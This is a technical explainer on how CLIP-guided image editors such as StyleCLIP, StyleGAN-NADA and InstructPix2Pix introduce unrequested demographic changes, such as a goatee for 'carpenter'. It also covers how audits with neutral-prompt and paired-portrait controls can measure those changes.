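# Demographic bias in CLIP-guided image generation and editing: how it arises, how to measure it and how to reduce it

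## CLIP, StyleGAN and what counts as demographic bias

CLIP-guided image editing changes a picture to match a written description. One model, often from the StyleGAN family, generates the picture. A second model, CLIP, scores how well the picture matches the description, and the system adjusts the picture to raise the score. Since 2021, researchers have used the two models to restyle hair, remove make-up and turn ordinary faces into celebrities, and a user can also ask for a person in a particular occupation. Demographic bias occurs when asking for an occupation also changes the person's perceived gender, ethnicity, skin tone or age.

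In *Discovering and Mitigating Biases in CLIP-based Image Editing*, Tanjim, Singh and colleagues gave a portrait of a woman and the text "Face of a carpenter" to StyleCLIP, an image editor that combines CLIP with StyleGAN. StyleCLIP added a goatee, although the text mentioned neither facial hair nor a man. They attribute the goatee to CLIP, which associates carpentry with men. Understanding why this is a failure, and what kind, requires knowing what each model does and what the user could fairly expect.

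### How CLIP scores a picture against a text

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the web, using 500,000 search queries drawn largely from English Wikipedia. The text replaced hand-made labels.

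CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Such a list is an embedding. It helps to picture it as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions, where the direction of the arrow carries the meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows *a* and *b* point the same way:

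cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, so dividing by it removes the effect of length. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In two dimensions, for example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0. When *a* is the embedding of a picture and *b* that of a text, the cosine similarity is the CLIP score.

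At the start of training, the scores are meaningless. Each step takes a batch of *N* pictures and their *N* captions, so *N* of the *N*² possible pairs are true. The step adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the false pairs. After many steps, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have similar embeddings, and the scores are useful even for sentences that weren't in the training data.

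This procedure rewards any regularity that helps to match captions to pictures. A chisel in a picture helps to match it to a caption containing "carpenter", and so does a beard if most of the carpenters in the data are men. Training has no step that separates what makes someone a carpenter from what the carpenters in the pictures happen to look like. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a study of a large public collection of web images and captions, adds that such captions describe the whole image and not particular people in it, which gives a model ample opportunity to learn associations with gender.

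### StyleGAN, latent codes and inversion

StyleGAN generates images, which CLIP cannot do, and it needs no text to do so. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. A generator produces pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs, which forces the generator to improve. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN along with Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of 70,000 face portraits that later work such as *Feature Quantization Improves GAN Training* (2020) also used.

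The generator makes a face from a latent code, a list of 512 numbers that can be drawn at random. An eight-layer mapping network converts this code into a second list of 512 numbers, which sets the "styles" of the main network. These are scale and offset values for the visual features at each of its 18 layers. The first layers work on a coarse 4 × 4 grid and the last on the full 1024 × 1024 pixels. By copying styles from one face to another, Karras and colleagues found that the coarse layers control pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses, the middle layers control smaller facial features, and the finest layers control mainly the colour scheme.

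The codes also reflect gaps in the training photographs. Karras and colleagues give the example of a collection with no long-haired men. Every random code has to produce a face that could have come from the collection, so the space of codes warps to exclude long-haired men. Making a face more masculine may then also shorten the hair. Such linked changes between attributes are called entanglement. The mapping network can undo much of the warping, but not necessarily all of it. StyleGAN can therefore add its own associations to an edit, separate from those in CLIP.

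A real photograph does not come with a latent code, so an editor has to find one first. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, describe this step, called inversion, as the search for a code from which the generator reproduces the photograph. One method starts with a guessed code, generates an image, compares it with the photograph, adjusts the code and repeats. This tends to give the closest likeness, but it is slow, and the resulting codes respond less well to edits. The alternative is an encoder, a network that learns to produce a code in a single pass.

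Neither method is exact. A single list of 512 numbers cannot reproduce every face, so editors commonly allow a separate list for each of the 18 layers, or 9,216 numbers. This improves the likeness, but the codes can then lie far from those used in training the generator, and edits start to warp the picture. Tov and colleagues designed their encoder, e4e, to produce codes that edit well, with a slightly worse likeness. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used e4e to prepare the celebrity portraits it edited.

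The face may already differ slightly from the photograph before the text has any effect, so an auditor who compares the edited picture with the original photograph will wrongly attribute that difference to the prompt.

### Editing a person and generating one

In the carpenter example, the goatee is an error because the picture already showed a woman before the prompt was applied. Tanjim and colleagues chose editing for their study because the person in the picture should remain the same person after the edit.

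Later work uses much the same standard, although many current editors are diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step and take written instructions. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, define the goal of face editing as a controlled change that preserves the rest of the image and the person's identity. They call any change beyond the request an "overedit", such as a new hair colour when the user asked only for a new hairstyle. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, apply the same idea to demographic appearance. Their prompts describe jobs and life circumstances but never ask for a different race, skin tone or gender, so any change in these can count as unintended. They treat age separately because some prompts do ask for an older face.

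Whether a change to a face counts as bias therefore depends on what the user requested, and a user may well ask for a different person. When Patashnik and colleagues edited portraits with the prompts "Beyonce" and "Donald Trump", they switched off the part of the system that keeps the edited face close to the original, because it would have worked against the request.

Preservation alone is not enough either, because an editor that returns the photograph unchanged preserves everyone's appearance but fails to make the requested edit. Seo and colleagues call an output "Soft Erasure" when the requested edit is missing or barely visible, and they score it separately from demographic change.

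Image generation, unlike editing, does not start with a person who must be preserved. The prompt "a picture of a carpenter" has to produce somebody, and one picture of a bearded man is unobjectionable. Bias can be seen only across many pictures. To measure it in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, Girrbach and colleagues aimed for 100 usable images per prompt, kept only those with exactly one person whose gender was readable, and calculated the share of women. Researchers must also choose a target for that share, such as equal numbers or the proportion in the actual workforce.

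Success at one task is little evidence of success at the other. Suppose an image editor receives portraits of fifty women and fifty men, and makes half of the women look like men and half of the men look like women. The output is as balanced as the input, but the editor has changed the apparent gender of fifty people. Because this failure affects women and men equally, it would be more a quality problem than a bias. Seo and colleagues therefore treat poor preservation as a question of fairness when it varies systematically with race, gender or age.

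### What an audit can see

An auditor can judge only the appearance of people in the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues explain that people commonly read clothing, hair and facial features as male or female, but these features do not establish how a person identifies. *REVISE* (2020), which presents a tool for finding bias in image collections, adds that sex assigned at birth is not visible in a picture either. The finding in the carpenter case therefore concerns perceived gender. The portrait used to look like a woman to most viewers and now looks more like a man.

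Most audits also sort faces into just two genders. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) describes a labelling project whose annotators could choose "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". The project left out "non-binary" because an identity is something people have to report for themselves. Girrbach and colleagues leave it out because annotators used it for less than 1% of people in one dataset that offered it, and because current models rarely produce it. They concede that the omission adds to the erasure of non-binary people. Using only two labels can also hide changes in an audit of editing. If an editing model gives long hair and make-up to an androgynous person whom the classifier had already marked as female, the label stays the same and the audit misses the change.

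Race is even harder. Tanjim and colleagues used a classifier from FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 faces in seven categories: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the labels came from paid online workers and a model trained on their answers, rather than from the people photographed, and the curators rechecked faces on which the workers and the model disagreed.

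Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, object to fixed categories of this kind for several reasons. The categories are poorly defined. "Indian", for example, might refer to a state whose borders came from a colonial partition, or to all of South Asia. Even a category defined by region includes people who look as if they belong in another, such as some populations of Northeast India who may look East Asian. Each category also combines hundreds of ethnic groups, so an audit cannot detect a bias against any one of them. Finally, a system with one label per face cannot represent multiracial people.

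Khan and Fu also tested whether racial categories with the same name are equivalent across datasets. They trained classifiers on four datasets and used them to label the same faces. The datasets had substantially different racial systems, and the classifiers were most likely to agree that a person labelled White was White if the person was blond.

Human annotators also disagree about race. Girrbach and colleagues had two annotators label 648 images, and their agreement on race and ethnicity had a Cohen's kappa of 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Much of the disagreement was among White, Latino and Middle Eastern, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. On gender, their classifier and the annotators never confused male with female. An audit that reports a shift from female to male is therefore more reliable than one that reports a shift from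 Latino to White, because two people may well assign different races to the same unedited photograph. Skin tone is a separate measurement. *REVISE* calls it a poor proxy for race, and an edit can lighten a face without moving it into another racial category.

One reason to keep imperfect categories is that, as Khan and Fu acknowledge, people are affected by the race others believe them to be. An unwanted edit changes that belief. Seo and colleagues use their scores only as signals about groups, not as labels for individuals.

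Another option is to ask the people in the pictures. Participants in FHIBE, a benchmark image collection from Sony AI, reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age group, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) reports that they could name more than one region of ancestry. Self-reports give an audit much better information about the photograph that goes into an editor, but not about the edited picture, because the altered face doesn't belong to a real person who could be asked.

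### What a carpenter prompt asks for

When a portrait of a woman is edited with the prompt "face of a carpenter", something has to change, or the edit has failed. An apron is a fair change because it belongs to the work, any carpenter might wear one, and the woman could take it off and be the same woman. Beards, however, are linked to carpentry because most carpenters have been men.

Suppose nine in ten of the carpenters in CLIP's training pictures were men. That figure could reasonably inform a decision about what mix of carpenters a generator should show, but it is irrelevant to the edit. It could help someone guess the gender of a carpenter they hadn't seen, but the user has supplied a photograph, so there is no need to guess. A user who wants a beard, or a man, can say so in the prompt.

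An edit can use tools and clothes to show that someone is a carpenter, so it should look convincing without the stereotype. Viewers may rely more on the stereotype when a job has no visible signs. Tanjim and colleagues mention administrative assistants, who have no uniform or dress code. A faithful edit for such a prompt might change very little, so a low score for edit success might be the right outcome.

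Framing also matters. A StyleGAN trained only on portraits can generate only portraits, which leave little room for an apron and none for a workbench. Adding a cap or safety glasses might still raise the CLIP score, but most of what the system can alter is the face. Tanjim and colleagues also used a version trained on about 30,000 stock photographs of people in various occupations, with clothing and equipment in view.

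## How a text prompt steers the generator, and where an unrequested change can enter

StyleCLIP uses CLIP's embeddings to choose new values for the numbers from which StyleGAN draws a face. Patashnik and colleagues developed three methods for this and timed them on a single consumer graphics card, a GTX 1080 Ti:

| Method | Preparation | Time per edit | Same change for every face? |
|---|---|---|---|
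| Latent optimisation | none | 98 seconds | no |
| Trained mapper | 10–12 hours for each prompt | 75 milliseconds | no |
| Global directions | 4 hours, once | 72 milliseconds | yes |

### Latent optimisation

Latent optimisation starts with the latent code that inversion found for the photograph and adjusts it in small steps until the picture fits the text. At each step the system generates the picture and calculates a penalty. It then works out how a small change to each of the 9,216 numbers in the code would affect the penalty, and moves the code in the direction that lowers it. StyleGAN and CLIP themselves stay fixed. The penalty is:

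CLIP distance(*G*(*w*), *t*) + λL2 ‖*w* − *w*₀‖ + λID × identity loss(*w*)

Here *w*₀ is the original code, *w* the current one, *G*(*w*) the picture that StyleGAN draws from it, and *t* the text. The CLIP distance is 1 minus the CLIP score, so it falls as the picture comes to match the text. The middle term measures how far the code has moved. The identity loss measures how far the face has moved from the original person:

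identity loss(*w*) = 1 − cos(*R*(*G*(*w*₀)), *R*(*G*(*w*)))

*R* is ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns a face into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person should give similar lists, with a cosine near 1 and a loss near 0. The reference face is *G*(*w*₀), StyleGAN's reproduction of the photograph, so if inversion altered the person's face, the identity loss preserves the altered version.

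The weights λL2 and λID set how strongly the loss penalizes changes to the latent code and to the face's identity. For the prompt "A woman without makeup", Patashnik and colleagues used 0.008 and 0.005. Suppose, for illustration, that a goatee raises the CLIP score for "face of a carpenter" by 0.02 and lowers the ArcFace similarity by 0.30. With these weights, the CLIP term falls by 0.02, but the identity term rises by only 0.005 × 0.30, or 0.0015. The system will therefore add the goatee unless doing so also requires a change to the latent code large enough to outweigh the gain. For the identity loss alone to prevent the goatee, λID would have to be above 0.02 / 0.30, or about 0.067.

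Patashnik and colleagues ran 200 to 300 steps per edit. They found the results so sensitive to the weights that they had to tune this method for every picture. That took too long, so they left the method out of their later comparisons.

### The trained mapper

The mapper replaces the search with a neural network trained for one prompt. The network takes the code *w* of any face and outputs a step *M*(*w*), and StyleGAN then generates the image *G*(*w* + *M*(*w*)). Training minimises the same three terms over many faces, with the size of the step as the middle term. The usual weights were 0.8 for the size of the step and 0.1 for the identity loss.

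When Patashnik and colleagues removed the identity loss, the mapper made large changes and no longer preserved the person. Doubling the weight on the size of the step, from 0.8 to 1.6, did not solve the problem, so a short step in the latent code can still produce a different person. A later section covers identity losses as a remedy for demographic change.

The mapper consists of three smaller networks, one each for StyleGAN's coarse, middle and fine layers, and a user can leave any of them out. Patashnik and colleagues left out the fine network for some hairstyle edits to preserve the colour scheme. This protects an attribute only if it is controlled by different layers from the one being edited. The coarse layers control both general hair style and face shape, so a mapper that can change one can also change the other.

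The mapper can tailor its step to each face, but the steps for a given prompt are similar. Across eight prompts, including "Mohawk" and "Surprised", the steps for different faces had an average cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.84. A prompt therefore pushes most faces in roughly the same direction, whatever they look like at the start. This led to the third method, which uses a single direction for every face.

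### Global directions

Global directions work on StyleGAN's style channels, which come after the latent code in the generator and control individual features more directly. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, counted 9,088 channels in a StyleGAN2 face generator and found 1,871 that consistently act on one region of the picture. Of these, 34.9% control clothes and 21% control hair, so edits can change clothing even in a face generator.

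The method first turns the prompt into a text direction. The user supplies a target text, such as "a sports car", and a neutral text, such as "a car". The system puts both into 80 sentence templates, for example "a bad photo of a car", and averages the embeddings for each. It then subtracts:

Δ*t* = average embedding(target) − average embedding(neutral)

and scales the result to length 1. The subtraction removes what the two texts have in common. With "face of a nurse" and "face", most of the content about faces cancels out. Everything that distinguishes a nurse from a face in general remains, and this includes any association between nurses and women.

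*Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (2023) lists the need for a neutral text as a limitation of StyleCLIP, since the user has to describe the original picture as well as the desired one. The choice of neutral text also affects the result. If it is "face of a woman", the subtraction would remove whatever "woman" contributes to the embedding, and the edit could make a female nurse look more masculine.

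Next, the system finds out which style channels change a picture along the text direction. It takes a random face, moves channel *c* down and up by five standard deviations, and gives both pictures to CLIP's image encoder. The difference between the two embeddings is Δ*i*(*c*). Over 100 such pairs, the relevance of the channel is:

relevance(*c*) = average of Δ*i*(*c*) · Δ*t*

Raising a channel with a large positive value, or lowering one with a large negative value, makes the picture more like the target text. The calculation assumes that a change in meaning, such as from brown hair to grey, has nearly the same direction in picture embeddings as in text embeddings. Patashnik and colleagues expect this assumption to hold well where CLIP had plenty of training data, and less well for unusual prompts.

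Moving every channel takes most of the four hours of preparation, but the picture differences do not depend on the prompt. For a new prompt, the system only has to compute Δ*t* and the relevance values. The edit then follows from two settings:

Δ*s*(*c*) = relevance(*c*) if |relevance(*c*)| ≥ β, and 0 otherwise

new picture = *G*(*s* + α Δ*s*)

In the last line, *s* is the original values of the style channels. The threshold β determines which channels change. The edit strength α determines how much they change, and a negative α reverses the edit.

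Patashnik and colleagues illustrate both settings with the prompt "grey hair". Raising α makes the hair greyer, and a negative α makes it darker. At β = 0.16, only the hair colour changes. When β drops to 0.11, the person also gets wrinkles and a differently shaped face, and so looks older, although the prompt asked only for grey hair. In a similar series with the prompt "a photo of a male face", only the facial features become more masculine at β = 0.40, but hair length and facial hair also change as β falls to 0.20.

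The same arithmetic applies to an occupation. The relevance values below are invented for a toy example with the prompt "nurse" and three style channels:

| Style channel | Relevance to "nurse" | At β = 0.16 | At β = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.20 | moves | moves |
| Hair length | 0.15 | stays fixed | moves |
| Jaw shape | 0.12 | stays fixed | moves |

At β = 0.16 the edit changes only the clothing. At β = 0.11 all three channels pass the threshold, and with α = 3 they move by 0.60, 0.45 and 0.36. A man in the original photograph would get a uniform, longer hair and a softer jaw. Reducing α to 1 would make the hair and jaw changes less noticeable, but it would shrink the change to the clothing by the same factor.

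The high threshold works here only because clothing has the highest relevance. If the values for clothing and jaw shape were swapped, β = 0.16 would change the jaw and leave the clothes alone. The threshold only separates strong associations from weak ones, so a strongly associated stereotype can pass it.

Users may not choose β directly. For the interactive version of StyleCLIP, Patashnik and colleagues set its starting value so that exactly 20 channels would move on a real face, with α = 3. A prompt with little visible connection to a face therefore still moves 20 channels, even if all of them have low relevance.

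Global directions work best for simple changes. With the prompt "without wrinkles", they removed the wrinkles and left most other features unchanged, while the mapper failed. With the prompt "Trump", the mapper captured the identity better, because a single average direction produced only general features such as blonde hair.

### Retraining the generator with StyleGAN-NADA

StyleCLIP can produce only images that its generator can already generate, so it cannot turn a portrait into a painting if StyleGAN was trained only on photographs. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit by using CLIP to change the generator itself. The user describes the current and desired outputs, such as "photo" and "3D render in the style of Pixar", and a few minutes of training alter the generator's weights without any example images.

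Gal and colleagues found that training the generator only to minimise the CLIP distance between its pictures and the target text fails in two ways. The generator can learn tiny pixel patterns that raise the CLIP score without making the picture look any more like the target. It can also lose variety. Suppose one picture of a doctor has a higher CLIP score than any other. A generator that produces this picture every time has the lowest possible average distance, so minimising the distance does nothing to preserve different faces.

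StyleGAN-NADA instead compares two copies of the generator. One stays frozen and the other learns. For each latent code, both copies draw a picture, and the training compares the change in the picture with the change in the text:

Δ*T* = embedding(target text) − embedding(source text)

Δ*I* = embedding(new picture) − embedding(frozen picture)

directional loss = 1 − cos(Δ*I*, Δ*T*)

A small example shows why this discourages collapse. Suppose CLIP's space has only two dimensions, with what distinguishes two faces on the horizontal axis and "doctor" on the vertical axis. The faces start at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and Δ*T* is (0, 1). If both become the same picture at (1, 1), their changes are (1, 1) and (0, 1). Only the second is parallel to the text direction, so the first has a loss of about 0.29. If the faces instead move to (0, 1) and (1, 1), both losses are zero and the faces remain as different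 as before.

Gal and colleagues saw this pattern when they adapted a dog-image generator to produce cats and plotted the images' embeddings. The embeddings collapsed into one region with the plain CLIP distance but stayed more spread out with the directional loss.

Edited faces can stay different from one another and still all shift toward one gender, however. Suppose that the horizontal axis runs from feminine to masculine and that the text direction for "doctor" is (0.5, 1). Both faces can reach zero loss by moving to (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 1), where they still differ from each other but both look more masculine. Gal and colleagues report that "doctor" produced mostly men and "nurse" mostly women.

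The training also limits which layers can change. Each step runs StyleCLIP's latent optimisation on some random codes, identifies the layers whose codes changed most, and retrains only those layers. This improves the images, but the selection also depends on CLIP, so it provides no independent protection against an association in CLIP.

### Optimising any picture with VQGAN-CLIP

VQGAN-CLIP applies latent optimisation to VQGAN, a generator that represents a picture through a learned "codebook" of visual elements. VQGAN is not restricted to faces and can draw landscapes, buildings and abstract scenes. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, which had been public since April 2021. Generation and editing differ only in the starting point, which is random noise for generation and an existing picture for editing.

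At each step, the system makes many altered copies of the current picture by cropping, flipping, recolouring and adding noise. CLIP compares each copy with the text. The system averages the results, because a single picture's score is an unreliable guide to the next step, and uses the average to adjust VQGAN's code. The picture is finished after 400 steps, which took about three minutes on a V100 graphics processor and nearly 16 minutes on an older K80.

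The objective contains the distance between the embeddings and a penalty for large values in the code, which reduces unwanted textures. Unlike StyleCLIP's objective, it has no identity loss and no term for the distance from the starting picture. When someone edits a portrait, the original person influences the result only as the starting point, and the result can look very different after 400 steps. Users can mask part of the picture to block changes to the corresponding part of the code. A mask over the face would preserve it, but would also prevent any requested change there.

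### Text as an input in InstructPix2Pix

InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model based on Stable Diffusion, uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the user's instruction into an input for the network. This is called CLIP text conditioning. During the edit, the model does not score the result with CLIP or adjust the picture to raise a CLIP score.

*InstructPix2Pix* learned to edit from examples. To create them, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) wrote instructions for 700 captions by hand and trained the language model GPT-3 to write more, which gave 454,445 sets of an original caption, an instruction and an edited caption. For instance, the instruction "have her ride a dragon" changes "photograph of a girl riding a horse" to "photograph of a girl riding a dragon". Stable Diffusion then generated an image for each original and edited caption. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt kept the two images in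 each pair similar, because even a small change in a caption can otherwise produce a very different scene.

Brooks and colleagues used CLIP to help select these examples. For each pair of captions, they generated 100 pairs of pictures and kept at most four. The two pictures had to be similar to each other, each picture had to match its caption, and the change between the pictures had to match the change between the captions. None of these filters specifically checks whether a person keeps the same apparent gender or skin tone. If Stable Diffusion drew a woman for the original caption and a man for the "doctor" caption, the pair could pass, and the model would learn the gender change as part of the edit.

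When the model edits a picture, it repeatedly predicts the noise to remove. It makes each prediction *n* three times: with no input, with the original picture, and with both the picture and the instruction. Two guidance scales determine how to combine them:

*n*(nothing) + *s*I × [*n*(picture) − *n*(nothing)] + *s*T × [*n*(picture, text) − *n*(picture)]

The first bracket isolates the effect of the original picture, and the second that of the instruction. If both scales are 1, everything cancels except *n*(picture, text), the ordinary prediction. Raising *s*I keeps the output closer to the original, and raising *s*T strengthens the edit. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with *s*I between 1 and 1.5 and *s*T between 5 and 10, and they adjusted both for each picture.

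With *s*T at 7.5, the formula multiplies everything the instruction contributes by 7.5. If the instruction "make them look like doctors" contributes a white coat and a slightly more masculine face, both effects grow. The formula has no counterpart to β that could discard the weaker effect, and *s*I preserves the whole picture, including the clothes that are supposed to change. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that their model reproduces correlations between profession and gender.

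Editors that follow written instructions have since improved greatly, but they still make changes that users didn't request. Seo and colleagues audited three of them in 2026, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Edit, and found that all three lightened skin on average.

### Where an unrequested change can enter

An unrequested change can come from associations in CLIP's text embedding, how the image encoder scores pictures, entangled style channels, or the range of faces the generator can generate. Several of these may contribute to the same edit, and different settings affect them.

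An unrequested change can enter through the text embedding. StyleCLIP, StyleGAN-NADA, VQGAN-CLIP and InstructPix2Pix all use CLIP's text encoder, so they can inherit its associations. Tanjim and colleagues found that the embedding of "a nurse" is very similar to that of "a female", and the embedding of "a doctor" to that of "a male". Which associations enter depends directly on the wording of the prompt and, in StyleCLIP and StyleGAN-NADA, on the text that describes the starting point. The strength settings α and *s*T determine how visible an association becomes, but don't remove it.

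*CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021) ranked many words by how well they matched a portrait when inserted into the sentence "A picture of a man with … hair". The best matches included words that do not describe hair, and CLIP generally seemed to ignore the prompt's grammar. A user who asks for "a carpenter without a beard" therefore can't be confident that "without" will have any effect, and mentioning the beard might even make one more likely.

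**The image encoder.** A system designed to raise the CLIP score will change whatever part of the picture affects it. Tanjim and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that mattered most for "An image of a plumber". The most important area was the equipment in a photograph of a male plumber, but the face in one of a female plumber, which CLIP ranked too low. For "An image of a farmer", the green background mattered in photographs of both men and women, but the women's faces also mattered. These are only a few selected photographs, but they suggest how an unrequested beard could appear. If the face affects the score for "plumber", changing the face is one way to raise it.

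*Fair Diffusion* (2023) ran an association test on CLIP and found that it associated men more with engineering and women more with caregiving, with an effect size of 0.57. CLIP's scores can also reflect accidents of the training data. For example, *CLIP2StyleGAN* describes portraits that matched "A picture of a csgo", a reference to a video game, much better than "A picture of a male".

This source affects latent optimisation, the mapper, StyleGAN-NADA and VQGAN-CLIP throughout their optimisation or training. It affects global directions through the relevance values, and InstructPix2Pix only through the selection of its training pictures. In StyleCLIP's first two methods, higher values of λL2 and λID more heavily penalise raising the score by changing the person. In latent optimisation and VQGAN-CLIP, each additional step can also move the image further from the original.

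**Entangled channels.** Some unrequested changes occur because the generator cannot make the requested change alone. Wu and colleagues measured how close each of StyleGAN's spaces comes to having one attribute per coordinate, using classifiers for features such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the style channels scored 0.75 and the ordinary 512-number code 0.54. In a separate comparison, the style channels scored 0.63 and the 9,216-number code, which StyleCLIP's optimisation and mapper use, scored 0.54. Editing style channels therefore reduces entanglement but does not eliminate it. Of the style channels, 3,040 control the conversion to colour, and none of these acts on a single region. An edit that uses them to brighten a uniform may brighten the skin too.

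The correlations often start in the training photographs. According to *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021), earlier research on Flickr-Faces-HQ found an imbalance in skin tones and a correlation between skin tone and hair length. A generator trained on these photographs could learn to change skin tone and hair length together.

Lowering β can add unrequested changes even when each channel controls only one attribute, as in the toy example, where hair length and jaw shape had separate channels. These changes come from CLIP's associations, and a higher β can exclude them. But if one channel controls both hair length and skin tone, no value of β can separate the two, and the user has to reduce α or choose another channel. *Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models* (2023) found that very large steps in the style space (large values of α) add unwanted features and distort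 the picture, and that a standard measure of image quality does not necessarily detect this.

An editing system can't preserve a person's appearance if its generator can't generate faces like theirs well. Patashnik and colleagues warn that edits may fail where the generator has poor coverage. *Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models* found that face generators are strongly skewed towards White faces and ages from 20 to 40, and that most fail to produce female attributes outside that age range. A portrait of a 65-year-old woman may therefore look younger or more masculine when an edit changes her latent code, even if the text has no association with age or gender.

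The main setting here is the choice of generator and training photographs, which the user of a finished editor usually cannot change. Inversion also matters, because a code that reproduces an unusual face accurately may lie in a region where edits work badly. For newly generated faces, another setting is truncation, which pulls random codes towards the average face. This improves quality but reduces variety. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) measured the racial composition of StyleGAN2's output with and without truncation.

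The generator contributes more when an edit keeps less of the original picture. *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models* (2023) varied the strength of text-guided edits and measured skin tone on a scale where higher values are lighter. For synthetic portraits of non-white people, the average shift rose from 10.33 at strength 0.6 to 17.45 at the maximum of 1.0. For portraits from a second dataset, CFD, it rose from 1.13 to 29.34. The experiment does not isolate the generator's effect, because a stronger edit also gives the text more influence.

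With StyleCLIP's global directions, an auditor can often trace a particular change, such as the carpenter's goatee, to its source. If the goatee already appears when StyleGAN redraws the inverted portrait with no text, the problem is inversion or the range of faces StyleGAN can produce. If not, the auditor can move the selected channels one at a time. If moving a single channel adds both a goatee and a cap, the two are entangled. If the goatee has its own channel, that channel has a high CLIP relevance, and the auditor can compare the text direction for "carpenter" with the one for "man" to see whether the association is already in the text embedding.

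## Measuring unintended demographic change in images

An auditor cannot tell from one portrait with an added goatee how often an editor makes such changes, or whether the word "carpenter" caused this one. To find out, the auditor edits many portraits under the same conditions and measures what changed besides the requested edit.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor first chooses source faces so that each group appears equally often. Seo and colleagues took 84 portraits from FairFace, one for every combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. They selected sharp, evenly lit, front-facing photographs by hand. But with only one photograph per combination, an audit cannot distinguish the effect of the group from the effect of the individual photograph. If the portrait of a Southeast Asian man in his fifties comes out much lighter, the reason may be his ethnicity or something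 particular to that photograph, such as the background.

Additional photographs improve the measurement only if they show people not already included. Nair and colleagues edited 517 photographs from one celebrity collection, but their age comparison for that collection relied on 41 photographs of just eight older people.

Next, the auditor writes prompts that name a role but no demographic attribute, such as "Face of a carpenter". Indirect references to demographic attributes are easy to miss. One of Seo and colleagues' prompts places the person in an area "marked for pregnancy-related priority use", so if a man's portrait comes out more feminine, the editor may be following the prompt rather than showing bias. Their supplementary set has 50 sentences about occupations, and 40 of these contain a gendered pronoun, as in "The carpenter met with the teacher so that he could fix the cabinets."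 This set is weak evidence about occupations, because a shift towards a male face could come from "he" as easily as from "carpenter".

The auditor then fixes the settings. A diffusion editor starts from random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. Using the same seed for two prompts removes one source of difference between their outputs. The edit strength, set by α in StyleCLIP and by the guidance scales in InstructPix2Pix, also has to stay the same. Seo and colleagues produced 5,040 edited images by applying 20 prompts to 84 portraits with three editors.

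Finally, the auditor scores each output against its source and compares the groups. Nair and colleagues summarise the gap between two groups with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values in one group would have to move, on average, to match those in the other. Suppose an edit reduces face similarity by 10% and 30% for two women, and by 20% for each of two men. The averages are equal, but the Wasserstein distance is 10 percentage points because the women's results are more spread out. The distance also doesn't show which group fared worse, so readers need the group averages as well.

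Nair and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The test shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often a gap at least as large appears. When a data set has many edits of the same few faces, the test should shuffle labels by person, so that all edits of one person share a label. Shuffling labels by edit would treat a thousand edits of eight people as if they came from a thousand people.

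### Controls

Comparing an edited portrait with the original measures the total change, including changes that any prompt would have caused. To isolate the effect of the occupation, the auditor also edits each portrait with a neutral prompt such as "a person". If the average male score of women's portraits rises by 0.25 with "carpenter" and by 0.10 with "person", the difference of 0.15 is the effect specific to carpentry.

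Neutral prompts carry demographic associations too. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) generated 400 images per prompt with each of two commercial generators. GPT Image 1.5 produced men in 99.2% of images for "a human being", 63.7% for "a person" and 27.5% for "someone". For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the share of men never exceeded 13.5%. These images were generated from scratch, and a source portrait should constrain an editor much more. Even so, an audit's baseline might depend heavily on the neutral wording chosen, so it is safer to use several.

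Another control is to make no edit. With StyleCLIP, the auditor measures the inverted portrait before adding any text, to separate inversion errors from the prompt's effect. Editors that require an instruction have no exact equivalent, but the auditor can approximate one with an instruction to keep something unchanged. Nair and colleagues' editing sequences happen to include a few such instructions, such as "Keep the baseball hat."

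Paired source portraits help distinguish a stereotype from a general drift. The auditor matches portraits of a man and a woman by race and age, then edits both with the same prompts. If "nurse" makes the man look more feminine and "carpenter" makes the woman look more masculine, the editor is probably following the occupations. If the woman looks more masculine under every prompt, the editor tends towards male faces in general. Seo and colleagues matched pairs this way for their supplementary test, but they gave both portraits to the editor in one request. Separate requests would be cleaner, because an editor given two faces can draw on either when editing each one.

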